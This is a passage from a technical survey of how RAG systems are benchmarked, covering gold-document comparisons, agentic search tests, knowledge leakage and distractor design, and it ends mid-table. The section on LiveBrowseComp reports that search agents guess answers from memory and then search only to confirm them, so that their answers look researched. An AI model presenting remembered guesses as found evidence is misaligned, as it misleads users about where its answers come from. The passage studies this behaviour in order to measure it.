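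A test of the whole pipeline gives the system a question and scores the final answer. It comes closest to what a user experiences, but one score cannot show which part failed. The TREC RAG track has separate tasks for retrieval and generation.

A small example shows how the three results fit together. Suppose that three systems each answer 58 of 100 questions correctly, that every question has one gold document, and that each generator is right 10% of the time when that document is missing. If the parts work together as well as they do separately, end-to-end accuracy should be about:

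recall × gold-document accuracy + (1 − recall) × accuracy without the gold document

| System | Recall at 5 | Gold-document accuracy | Expected end-to-end accuracy | Actual end-to-end accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 58% | 58% |
| B | 96% | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 82% | 58% |

System A has a retrieval problem. A perfect retriever would raise its score to 90%, while a perfect generator working from the documents it already retrieves would raise it only to 64%. For system B, a perfect retriever would add just 2 points, so the developer should work on the generator. System C has a good retriever and a good generator but still loses 24 points when they are combined. Distractors are the likely cause, because the gold-document test leaves them out. The next step would be a noise test like RGB's.

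The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes that questions whose documents are hard to find are no harder to answer than others, which is often untrue. It is also unreliable for multi-hop questions, because an average recall of 50% could mean that half the questions had all their evidence or that every question had half of it.

### Gold documents against real retrieval in 2024

Tang and Yang (2024), in *MultiHop-RAG*, applied this comparison to questions that need several documents. They collected 609 English news articles from late 2023, and GPT-4 wrote 2,556 questions, most linking two to four articles through a shared name or topic. One question, for example, describes articles from three outlets on AI voice cloning, "reaction" videos and young people's use of apps at night, and asks which platform they have in common (YouTube). The collection does not contain answers to 301 of the questions.

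Tang and Yang first compared eight encoders as retrievers, with and without a re-ranking model. The best combination retrieved 66% of the evidence in its top four passages and 75% in its top ten. They then gave six language models either the top six passages from that combination or the gold evidence.

| Model | Accuracy with retrieved passages | Accuracy with gold evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56% | 89% |
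| PaLM | 47% | 74% |
| ChatGPT | 44% | 57% |
| Claude 2.1 | 52% | 56% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 2 70B | 28% | 32% |

GPT-4 scored 33 points lower with retrieved text than with gold evidence, but the two columns cover different questions. The retrieval run includes the 301 unanswerable questions, and the gold-evidence run leaves them out because they have no evidence. If GPT-4 declined all 301 correctly, it was right on only 50% of the answerable questions. If it got all 301 wrong, it was right on 63%. Poor retrieval therefore lowered its accuracy on answerable questions by 26 to 39 points, and probably by closer to 39, since GPT-4 did fairly well on the unanswerable questions.

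Claude 2.1, Mixtral and Llama 2 gained only 4 points from the gold evidence, so a better retriever would hardly have helped them. Mixtral, for instance, often misread negations and put events in the wrong order. The scores may also include some lucky guesses, because nearly two thirds of the answerable questions are of types whose answer is usually "yes", "no", "before" or "after". The comparison has no closed-book scores to show how well a model would do by guessing alone.

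*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) did include a closed-book run. Its benchmark, FRAMES, has 824 questions that each need between 2 and 15 Wikipedia articles. A language model wrote the first questions, but more than 30% contained invented material, so people wrote the final set. A typical question mentions that Leonardo DiCaprio once won the Oscar for best actor and asks who won the costume design award sixteen years earlier. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024.

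| Documents supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.8% |
| Best two articles by BM25 | 45.2% |
| Best four articles by BM25 | 47.4% |
| Articles from five rounds of the model's own searches | 66% |
| All gold articles | 72.9% |

Retrieval using the question itself as the query raised the model's score by under 7 points over answering from memory, because BM25 found few of the needed articles. Its first two results included 12% of them, and its first four included 15%. With four retrieved articles, the model fell 52.6 points short of a perfect score. Giving it the gold articles instead recovered 25.5 of those points, about half. The other 27.1 points were lost even with all the evidence in the prompt, and about 80% of those errors were on questions that involved calculation, reading tables or converting the result into another form, such as Roman numerals.

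In the multi-step run, the model wrote five queries in each of five rounds and read up to ten articles per query. The retriever was still BM25, so the improvement came from better queries and more reading. An earlier version without advice on planning reached only about 52% because the model kept writing similar queries. The score rose to 66% in the later version, which Krishna and colleagues credit to example queries and an instruction not to repeat searches. But the earlier version read only two articles per query, so some of the gain may come from the extra articles. On calculation questions, the multi-step run beat the gold-article run, so gold-article accuracy is a good estimate of the upper limit, but a system can exceed it.

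Meta's *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the questions the same and adds sources in stages. It has 4,409 questions on finance, sports, music, films and general subjects. Each question comes with up to 50 web pages saved from a search engine, and systems can also query a knowledge graph of 2.6 million entities through simulated APIs. In Task 1, a system gets up to five of the pages, drawn at random from the top ten results. Task 2 adds the knowledge graph. Task 3 keeps the graph and supplies all the saved pages, so the system has to rank them.

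A correct answer scores 1 point, a missing answer 0 and a wrong answer −1. The average score is called truthfulness. The table shows the results, in percent, for GPT-4 Turbo with a simple RAG set-up.

| Setting | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 33.5 | 13.5 | 53.0 | 20.0 |
| Task 1: five pages | 35.9 | 28.2 | 35.9 | 7.7 |
| Task 2: five pages and graph | 41.3 | 25.1 | 33.6 | 16.2 |
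| Task 3: 50 pages and graph | 43.6 | 30.1 | 26.3 | 13.4 |

Giving the model retrieved pages raised its accuracy by 10 points but more than doubled its wrong answers, because it declined to answer half as often and many of the additional answers were wrong. Accuracy alone would not have shown the increase in wrong answers.

Yang, Sun and colleagues estimate that the first five search results contain the answer to 69% of the questions, and the full set of 50 contains the answer to 85%. For more than 30% of the questions, the answer was in the saved pages but did not fit into the prompt, so much of the difficulty was in choosing what to show the model. Because the team saved the pages in advance, CRAG does not test the search engine. None of its three tasks provides gold documents alone, so it is also hard to tell how often the model misread an answer that was in its prompt.

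The team also put the questions to five commercial systems, which used their own search. The best, Microsoft's Copilot Pro, gave perfect answers to 63% of the questions, and the five systems were wrong on 16% to 25%. The graders saw only the finished answers, so no one outside those companies could have traced the errors to a particular part of a system.

### When the model runs its own searches

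The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. Newer systems are often agentic and run their own searches, much as Gemini did in FRAMES's multi-step run. OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that are very hard to research but have short, easily checked answers. Systems tested on it search the live web, so two scores may differ because of the model, the search engine or changes to the web between runs.

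In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it find web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages, and 830 questions remained. The team added distractors by splitting each question into simpler queries and saving the search results. On average, a question has 6.1 documents labelled as evidence. These are gold documents in the usual sense, but the team uses that name only for the 2.9 that contain the final answer. Since o3 found most of the evidence, the remaining questions may be skewed towards ones that a model can research.

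When the collection is fixed, researchers can test different retrievers with the same model, or different models with the same retriever. They can also skip retrieval and give the model all the evidence.

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a learned retriever | Accuracy with all evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | Not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
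| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

GPT-4.1 answered almost every question correctly when given all the evidence. When it had to search for the evidence itself, a better retriever raised its score by 21 points but still left it 58 points below its score with all the evidence. Most of that gap came from how it searched, since GPT-5 scored twice as high with the same retriever. GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question, GPT-4.1 about 9 and Qwen3-32B fewer than one. Deciding what to search for is therefore a separate skill, which tests of the retriever or generator alone don't measure.

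It also makes recall at k a weaker predictor of a system's performance. With the full question as the query, BM25's recall at 5 was 1.2%, compared with 14.5% for the learned retriever. Yet GPT-5 with BM25 found 62% of the evidence over a whole run, because it broke the question into many smaller searches. Chen, Ma and colleagues therefore report agents' recall over the entire run.

The harness, the program that connects the model to the search tool, also affects accuracy. In the main experiments it returned only the first 512 tokens of each document, which contained the answer for 86.5% of the questions. When GPT-4.1 was given a second tool for opening whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark to compare harnesses with the model held fixed. The paper's own harness searches long passages but returns only the most relevant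 snippet from each, and the model can ask for more context. It had the highest accuracy with all three models tested, including GPT-5.4.

A collection gathered around 830 questions is much smaller than the web, so Chen, Ma and colleagues added general web pages until it was nearly 100 times larger. The learned retriever's recall at 5 fell from 14.5% to 11.6%, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy with that retriever fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. They conclude that the small collection is adequate because the retrievers ranked in the same order on both. But they ran this check only with two weak agents that made fewer than two searches per question, so the result shows little about stronger agents. Vuong and colleagues also tested related question sets on 6 million Wikipedia articles and on 553 million documents.

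Some newer systems have no separate retriever to test. The agents in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) search the BrowseComp-Plus documents with ordinary terminal commands and no index. Recall at k on the original question does not apply to them, but researchers can still compare their accuracy with that of other systems.

The official BrowseComp-Plus leaderboard ranks agents and retrievers separately. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a top score of 78.4%, from January 2026, for GPT-5 with a retriever from the company Mixedbread. It also lists 71.7% for what appears to be the GPT-5 run that the 2025 paper reports as 70.1%. The difference may come from the judge, since GPT-4.1 graded the answers in the paper and the official protocol described in *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) uses Qwen3-32B. A gap of a point or two between published scores is therefore weak evidence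 that one system is better than another.

Newer frontier models score higher on the live web. Steel.dev, which tracks results, lists Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% on the original BrowseComp in July 2026. That figure is not comparable with the 78.4%, because the questions, documents and harness all differ. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, uses BrowseComp-Plus for models of up to 36 billion parameters and the live version for the largest models, and cautions that harnesses differ between the models in the live comparison. A fixed collection also does not prevent models from answering from memory, a problem that a related test, LiveBrowseComp, addresses. GPT-5.2 scored 28.0% on LiveBrowseComp and 65.8% on BrowseComp, according to *Glasseek* (2026).

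### When agents build the retriever

*AutoRAGBench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can build a retriever from scratch, as a developer would. Each agent gets a document collection, example questions with answers, one GPU and six hours. Five small language models, which the agent cannot use, then answer hidden test questions from the passages its retriever returns. The nine tasks include Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MultiHop-RAG, medical questions and questions about a knowledge graph. The same five models write the answers for every system, so differences in score come from the retrieved passages. Because the benchmark scores the answers, nobody has to label gold documents.

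| System | Average score over nine tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, the best agent | 56.1 |
| Standard reference system | 46.4 |
| Best published human method on each task | 44.4 |
| BM25 alone | 36.7 |
| No documents | 25.3 |

The best agent beat the human baseline by 11.7 points, but its lead falls to 9 points against a stronger baseline. For each task, Zhang and colleagues took the highest score among thirteen published methods, which they had adapted to their own rules. A method scored zero on any task where development took longer than 24 hours. The resulting baseline does worse than the reference system, a simple human-designed combination of BM25, a learned retriever and a re-ranker. Taking the better of the two on each task gives the stronger baseline, with a score of 47.1. The agent still wins clearly, and it also improved seven existing human-designed systems by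 16.6 points on average.

The best agent-built system beat the reference by 27 points on one of the knowledge-graph tasks, but by only 1.5 points on Natural Questions and on a fact-checking task. The small gains could mean that retrieval was already good enough or that the five small models could not use better passages. A run with gold documents would show which explanation is right, but the main results do not include one. GPT-6.1 Sol came first with all five small models, and the top four agents kept the same order, so the ranking does not depend on any single small model. It has not been tested with a much stronger generator.

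### Measuring speed, memory and energy

Some recent benchmarks measure a RAG system's speed and use of computing resources. *RAGPerf* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) records throughput, memory and processor use separately for each stage of the pipeline. It can also add, change and delete documents while questions arrive, which the question-answering datasets never do. It also reports recall and answer accuracy, so a developer can check whether a faster setting gives worse answers.

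*RAGMark* (2026) runs similar tests on machines with a few GPUs and records delay and energy for each question. In its tests of a basic pipeline, finding the passages took less than 35 milliseconds, and generation took most of the time. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the wait for the first word rose from 64 milliseconds with no passages to 322 with ten. Processing one question with ten passages used about 158 joules on the main GPU. Keeping only the best passages after re-ranking cut this to 76 joules, and also compressing the remaining text cut it to 53, a total reduction of 66%. Re-ranking barely changed answer quality, as measured by word overlap with reference answers, and retrieving more than three passages improved it little further. On these mostly single-fact questions, a developer could save about half the energy by giving the model less text.

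## Writing questions a model cannot answer from memory

Comparisons of retrievers and generators are of little use to a developer if the model can answer the questions from parametric knowledge, because a right answer is then no evidence that retrieval worked. Researchers call this problem knowledge leakage. Benchmark builders have tried writing questions about recent events, inventing facts, replacing names or values in existing material, and discarding questions that a model can already answer. All four methods reduce leakage, but they can make the questions less realistic, less comparable over time, or faulty.

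### Measuring leakage

In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define two measures:

leakage error = accuracy without documents

answerability accuracy = accuracy with gold documents − accuracy without documents

Leakage error is another name for closed-book accuracy, and it should be low in a good benchmark. Answerability accuracy should be high, because it estimates how much a perfect retriever could add to the score. Liu and colleagues measured both on samples from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and QASC, a set of school science questions with eight answer options each.

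| Dataset (questions) | GPT-5, no documents | GPT-5, gold documents | GPT-5, answerability | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no documents | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (74) | .500 | .838 | .338 | .459 | .311 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (70) | .629 | .829 | .200 | .386 | .400 |
| QASC (100) | .750 | .930 | .180 | .820 | .770 |

On QASC, GPT-5 answered three quarters of the questions without any supporting text, so perfect retrieval could add only 18 points. A retriever that found the evidence for half the questions might score only 9 points below a perfect one. The same effect appears with real systems on HotpotQA, where Liu and colleagues ran four retrieval systems with GPT-5. All four scored between 83.8% and 86.5%, a difference of two questions out of 74.

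Leakage error does not distinguish memory from guessing. A model that picks at random gets 12.5% on QASC, and one that can rule out implausible options gets more. Leakage error also depends on both the model and the dataset. GPT-5 leaked on 63% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 39%.

Leakage usually gets worse with time because newer models train on more text, including copies of the benchmarks themselves. Liu and colleagues call this benchmark ageing. For example, MuSiQue's questions, released in 2021, were intended to be unanswerable without the reference text, but *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, scores over 26% F1 on them with no documents.

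### Asking about recent events

The simplest remedy is to ask about events that happened after the model's training, as RGB did with news articles. In *NEOQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how long such questions stay unanswerable from memory. They extended RealTimeQA, a series of weekly multiple-choice news quizzes that began in June 2022, to September 2024. They then gave the questions, without any documents, to GPT-4 Turbo, whose knowledge ended in December 2023 according to OpenAI.

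GPT-4 Turbo did better on older questions, and its accuracy dropped sharply around March 2023, nine months before the reported cutoff. Glockner and colleagues suggest that this gap arises because developers state cutoffs conservatively and the effective date differs between sources. Even on news the model could not have seen, accuracy stayed above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because common sense eliminates some of them. The 2022 quizzes therefore largely tested GPT-4 Turbo's memory, although they had been a fair test of retrieval for models of that year.

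Builders can respond by replacing the questions regularly. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates this so that anyone can produce a new benchmark on any day. A program collects the past 24 hours of articles from news sites, and GPT-4.1 writes five multiple-choice questions about each article. A second GPT-4.1 prompt discards questions that refer to "the article", leave the date unclear or use vague descriptions such as "the official". The run for 22 March 2025 produced 2,350 questions and cost about $4.21. Each run gets a signature that records the model version, its settings, the date and a random identifier, so that other researchers can find and reuse the same set.

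Although the questions were new, GPT-4o still scored 60.0% on the March set without documents, compared with 96.6% when given the right article. Li and colleagues also asked open-ended questions about the same kind of facts, which required the model to produce an answer instead of choosing from four options.

| GPT-4o on OKBench | No documents | Source article supplied | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
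| Multiple choice | 60.0% | 96.6% | 36.6 points |
| Open-ended | 17.7% | 91.8% | 74.1 points |

Changing the questions from multiple-choice to open-ended doubled how much retrieval could help. Most of the apparent knowledge in the multiple-choice version therefore came from recognising or inferring the right option. Li and colleagues focused on the multiple-choice version because the two versions showed similar trends, but the open-ended version is the better test of retrieval.

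Some of the remaining leakage occurs because new articles contain old facts. Four annotators reviewed 200 questions and found 92% of them clear, but only 66% both clear and fresh. A question about George Foreman's birth date failed because people knew the answer decades before that day's article. The annotators often disagreed about freshness, so 66% is a rough figure. Still, the automatic check clearly lets old facts through, since it tests clarity but not whether the fact is new. For example, the paper's own sample questions include one asking in which year Pope Francis lost part of a lung (1957).

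*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) dealt with old facts more carefully. The researchers used the wiki of the video game Minecraft, where every page has a dated history, and split it at 31 March 2025. For questions about new content, they took facts only from pages created after that date. A language model listed facts that were missing from the most similar older passages, another model checked that the older wiki did not contain the answer, and the researchers then reviewed the questions by hand. They also tested each model on the questions without retrieval, because its training data might include the newer pages. As models are trained on more recent data, the team can move the date forward and generate a new set of questions.

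Glockner and colleagues point out that because every new set contains different questions, a change in score between March and June may come from the questions and not from the model. OKBench's signatures let two teams test on the same set, but that set then starts to age. Researchers could rerun older models on every new set. The questions cost only $4 a set, but the reruns cost more, and a company may have withdrawn an older model by then.

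### Inventing the facts

A benchmark about invented companies and events should not go out of date. LIT-RAGBench uses fictional companies on a small scale, while NeoQA, by Glockner and colleagues, uses whole sequences of fictional news, with 15 timelines of ten events each. In one timeline, a blogger named Selvia Renek questions where a company called Amber Glaze Delights gets its ingredients, and a dispute over ethical certification follows.

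GPT-4o wrote all the material. For each event, it produced an outline of 20 to 30 one-sentence facts and updated a record of the people, places and organisations involved. After each event, the model proposed several incompatible continuations and a program chose one at random, so that the story would not follow real events under changed names. The team also compared the invented names with Wikipedia. GPT-4o then wrote 1,800 news articles from selected facts, in four styles such as "objective" and "sensational".

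Because the builders knew which facts each article contained and which facts each question required, they could add or remove evidence precisely. NeoQA has four types of question:

- Multi-hop questions link two facts through an unnamed person or organisation. One asks what the author of an investigative piece tied to the hashtag #SourcingScandal questioned about the certification programme.
- Time-span questions ask how many days passed between two events.
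- False-premise questions change a detail so that the question contradicts the articles, for example by asking what the blogger said about the programme's cost when the articles report a doubt about its strength.
- Uncertain-specificity questions add a detail that the articles neither confirm nor deny.

The last two types never have an answer. The team also made unanswerable versions of the first two by withholding an article that the answer needs.

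Answers about fiction cannot be checked against an outside source, so quality control was strict. GPT-4o had to answer each multi-hop and time-span question from the selected facts alone, and the team deleted the 1,122 questions (42.5%) on which it failed. Another model checked the articles and agreed with the labels in 98.1% of cases where a fact was supposed to appear and 92.2% of cases where it was supposed to be absent. Three people judged each of 350 finished items, and their majority answer matched the label 94% of the time. They agreed with one another only moderately (Fleiss's kappa was 0.516, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

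Models chose from seven options, one of them "unanswerable", and received all the timeline's articles up to the date of the question. The table gives accuracy in percent for two models from 2024. The GPT-4 Turbo figures come from a sample of 499 items.

| Question type | Qwen2.5 32B, evidence complete | Qwen2.5 32B, should decline | GPT-4 Turbo, evidence complete | GPT-4 Turbo, should decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
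| Multi-hop | 79.4 | 41.7 | 88 | 25.3 |
| Time-span | 67.3 | 62.1 | 84 | 58 |
| False premise | – | 38.6 | – | 15 |
| Uncertain specificity | – | 26.7 | – | 15 |

Glockner and colleagues score models by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on answerable and unanswerable items, which is low if either accuracy is low. Qwen2.5 32B scored 53.2, the best of the seven models they ran on the full test. GPT-4 Turbo scored 42.4 on its sample.

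When NeoQA removed the article identifying the unnamed person in a question but kept the article containing the answer, 70% to 91% of the models' errors came from answering as if nothing were missing. If the people were real, a benchmark could not fairly count such an answer as an error, because the model might properly have supplied the missing link from memory. NeoQA's people are invented and the link appears only in the missing article, so the model must have skipped a step.

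Models can sometimes answer questions about fictional events without documents, even though they cannot have memorized the answers. Without any articles, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 53.6% of a sample of multi-hop questions and 24.4% of time-span questions, where guessing among the four options gives 25%. Glockner and colleagues looked for giveaways in the questions and options and found none. They suspect that the stories and options, which GPT-4o wrote, follow word patterns to which a related model assigns high probability. Alternatively, the correct option may usually be the one that best fits an ordinary news story. Under either explanation, the fiction is predictable enough for a model to guess well, so builders need a no-document run for fictional benchmarks too.

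Realism is harder to measure. Glockner and colleagues did not test how natural the articles sound because there are no real reports of the same events to compare them with. They warn that long stories written by language models often contain inconsistencies. A single model wrote the articles, the questions and the wrong options, so the articles are probably tidier than the documents a search engine would return.

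### Replacing names and values

Builders can keep more realism by starting from an existing benchmark and changing only what a model might remember. SeedRG, a program by Liu and colleagues, takes a question with its documents and answer, and draws a graph of the steps that link the people and things in them. GPT-4o-mini then replaces each name with an invented one of the same kind, and the program makes the same replacement in the question, documents and answer. For instance, a question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer becomes one about the lead singer of "Mellow Vibes Harmony", and the answer changes from "Italian-Scottish" to "Galician-Welsh".

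The program then redraws the graph and rejects the item if the steps have changed. It also asks a language model the new question three times without documents and rejects the item if any reply contains the answer. Rejected items get new names and go through the checks again.

Liu and colleagues compared this with simply telling a model to write new questions about different things. One of the resulting questions asked for the nationality of the director of "Pan's Labyrinth", which any large model can answer from memory. Another invented a band called The Echoes with a guitarist named Alex Chen, but the model answering it replied "Vic Briggs", drawing on a real band with that name. By their count, at most 11% of the questions written this way avoided both kinds of problem.

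SeedRG reduced GPT-5's leakage on HotpotQA almost to zero, but accuracy with gold documents also fell by about half. The paper reports leakage and answerability, which add up to the accuracy with gold documents.

| GPT-5 on 74 HotpotQA questions | Original | SeedRG version |
|---|---|---|
| No documents (leakage error) | .500 (37 right) | .014 (1 right) |
| Gold documents | .838 (62 right) | .432 (32 right) |
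| Answerability accuracy | .338 | .418 |

Answerability is 8 points higher on the new version, which makes it better by the paper's measure. But answerability is accuracy with the gold documents minus accuracy without them, so it can rise simply because accuracy without them fell. The highest possible value was .500 on the original questions and .986 on the new ones, and GPT-5 achieved 68% of the possible gain on the original but only 42% on the new version. A benchmark with a third of its questions broken could still score higher on this measure than one with sound questions that models can often answer from memory, so builders should also report gold-document accuracy.

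GPT-5's score fell from 84% to 43%, a loss of 30 questions, even though it had the right documents. Part of the old score must have come from memory. If GPT-5 would answer all 37 remembered questions correctly with or without documents, then it got 25 of the other 37 (68%) right by reading. If 68% is its true reading accuracy, memory inflated the old score by about 16 points. The rest of the drop, from 68% to 43%, still needs an explanation.

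*SynthWorlds* suggests that unfamiliar names alone need not make reading harder, even though a model that half remembers a band can use that memory to fill a gap in the article or tell two members apart. Gu and colleagues took linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a model write about 6,000 documents in two versions with the same sentences. In one version the names are real, and in the other Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale, with the University of Toronto changing to match. Without documents, the models tested scored about 20 F1 on multi-hop questions with real names and close to 0 with invented ones. When given ten documents, made up of the gold documents and distractors, they did as well or better with the invented names. Gu and colleagues think that memory can distract a model from the text.

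That leaves faulty items as a likely cause. Swapping names in finished prose can introduce errors, since an article may also use a person's nickname or mention a birthplace that doesn't fit the new nationality. Gu and colleagues avoided this by writing both versions from the same underlying facts. SeedRG's two checks would miss many such errors, because one compares the structure of the reasoning and the other confirms that the question can't be answered without documents. Neither tests whether a model can answer the new question from the new documents, the check that led Glockner and colleagues to delete 42.5% of their questions.

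The other models' results suggest that faulty questions can explain only some of GPT-5's 42 failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 54 of the 74 new questions correctly with gold documents, compared with 69 of the originals, so most of the new questions must be sound. Even if faults caused all 20 of Claude's errors, they would account for only about half of GPT-5's. GPT-5 may also be stricter about evidence that does not quite fit the question. Counting its refusals and wrong answers separately would help to settle this, as would checking the 42 failures by hand, which would take an afternoon.

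Despite these doubts, SeedRG distinguishes between retrieval systems that the original questions could not separate. The four systems that scored about 85% with GPT-5 ranged from 30% to 47% on the new HotpotQA questions. When Liu and colleagues regenerated the 2WikiMultihopQA set four times, the ranking was stable. Random faults lower every system's score without favouring one, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores. However, the sample has only 74 questions, and the best two systems were two questions apart.

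PRGB, from Tan and colleagues, keeps the real names and changes the values. It starts from facts made up of a subject, a relation and a value, such as the 2016 Olympics, host country and Brazil. Language models wrote documents about these facts with a blank in place of the value. For each test, a program fills the blank with one of several values of the same type and works out the matching answer. A model answers each question three times, with a different value in the document each time, and its score is the average. A model that answers from memory fails whenever the document gives a value other than the true one.

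Repeating a question with different values also shows how consistently a model answers it. In tests, Qwen2.5 models of several sizes answered about 30% of items correctly with some values and wrongly with others. A benchmark that used a single value would have marked each of those items simply right or wrong, depending on the value chosen.

PRGB contains 3,887 English and 3,387 Chinese items in three groups. Filtering questions have the answer in one document among distractors of increasing similarity, combination questions need values from several documents, and reasoning questions require an inference. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in English, with 95% on filtering, 85% on combination and 76% on reasoning. GPT-4o scored 82%, 61% and 45%. Qwen3 8B, a small model, did better than GPT-4o in all three groups. Tan and colleagues partly blame the string-based scoring for results like this, because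 larger models tend to paraphrase, and GPT-4 models often gave the month and year of an event but left out the day.

Replacing values can also introduce errors. Tan and colleagues ran several strong models on the easiest version of the data, with the facts supplied and no distractors, and found that several models failed on about 30% of the items. People then checked those items by hand and corrected values that conflicted with the rest of the document and answers that did not match the inserted value. Because this check covers only items that models get wrong, it would miss a wrong reference answer that the models happened to give too.

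Keeping real names also changes what a score means. If a document places the 2016 Olympics in Canada, a model has good reason to object. That objection would earn credit in RGB's counterfactual test but counts as an error in PRGB. PRGB therefore measures whether a model follows its documents even when they contradict its own knowledge, while invented names, as in SeedRG, create no such conflict. The model with the highest PRGB score may not be the best choice for a developer whose documents may contain errors.

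### Removing what a model already knows

Filtering is the easiest remedy, because a builder only has to run the questions without documents and delete those the model gets right. ToolQA, a benchmark from 2023, included maths problems that ChatGPT had got wrong at the time. Gu and colleagues cite later work suggesting that newer models have memorised many of the answers. The filter removed only the questions ChatGPT could answer, and each new model can answer different ones.

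What a model can answer from memory also differs between models of the same age. After SeedRG's filtering, GPT-5 answered only one of the 74 questions in the new HotpotQA set without documents, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered ten. Filtering with one model also puts that model at a disadvantage in a comparison, because it removes the questions that model can answer from memory but leaves in some that other models can. Filtering with a panel of models from different companies would be fairer, but it would remove more questions.

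Filtering out the questions a model answers correctly from memory also raises the share of questions whose reference answers are wrong. A model is unlikely to produce a wrong reference answer from memory, so these questions usually survive the filter. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers and that the model knows half of the other 950. If the filter removes those 475 sound questions and no faulty ones, the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 9.5%. People should therefore check the answers after filtering, when there are also fewer to check.

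### Search agents that check what they already know

Agents that run their own searches make leakage harder to detect, because a model can guess an answer and then look for a page that confirms it. The answer then comes with a source and appears to have been found by searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) presents three tests of this behaviour on BrowseComp and related benchmarks, using agents from early 2026.

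In the first test, MiniMax M2.5 had no search tools but still answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts. Counting the best of four is generous, but the figure is striking because BrowseComp's questions are supposed to need long research.

The researchers next gave the agents the fixed BrowseComp-Plus collection with every supporting document removed, leaving only distractors and unrelated pages. The six models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models without search. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The researchers conclude that the agents use search to confirm their own guesses, and abandon a correct guess when nothing confirms it. The instructions may explain part of the difference. The prompt for the run without tools told the models to commit to an answer and guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to cross-check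 sources and note uncertainty. An agent that found no support and declined to answer would score zero here, although many users of a RAG system would want it to decline.

The third test traced where the agents' search terms came from. For every model, more than half of the queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved page. A human researcher would often start from a guess too, so this is not necessarily a fault. But it is much harder to defend that when the agents retrieved a supporting document, they used it within the next three steps less than a third of the time.

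To measure search without help from memory, the researchers had people write 335 new questions, each with at least one clue that depends on a fact published in the previous 90 days. The facts come from six databases covering news, films, video games, sports, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and a filter removed widely reported events. One question combines a software flaw published in 2026 with an older flaw in an email marketing tool and asks for the year of the older one (2020). Reviewers discarded a question if their searches found older pages that could replace the recent ones, or if any of three testers solved it within 30 minutes.

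No model answered more than 2% of the new questions without tools. The table compares scores with tools, averaged over four attempts, for eight of the eleven models.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
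| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |

The new questions were about as hard for people as the BrowseComp ones. A separate group of annotators, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar times. SeedRG has no such comparison, so its new questions could just be harder. Here, memory is the most likely reason for most of the drop. Another possible reason is that all agents used a single search service, which may cover obscure recent pages poorly.

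The ranking changed less than the scores. GLM 5.1 beat DeepSeek V3.2 by almost 17 points on BrowseComp but trailed it by almost 4 on the new questions. Even so, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.74 (1 would mean an identical order), compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. BrowseComp is still a fair guide to which agents are strong, but its scores are a poor estimate of how often agents will find something they do not already know.

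LiveBrowseComp will go out of date like the quizzes in RealTimeQA, because its questions depend on facts from early 2026, which models trained since then may have learned. Replacing the questions takes trained writers, several rounds of review and testers who spend hours on a single question, so renewing the benchmark costs more than the few dollars a day that Li and colleagues need for OKBench.

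## Building the document set: distractors, order and false information

A real search usually returns the gold document along with pages about a similar event, pages that are out of date and pages that are wrong. To imitate this, benchmark builders decide which unhelpful documents to add, how many, what order to put the documents in, and whether any state something false. These decisions affect scores a great deal. In *Magic Mushroom*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B two mixtures of documents, each with 30% gold documents, and the model scored 75 out of 100 on one and 47 on the other.

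### How builders make distractors

Benchmark builders use four main kinds of unhelpful document. Random documents are not strictly distractors, because they are not about the question's subject.

| Kind | How a builder makes it | What it simulates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
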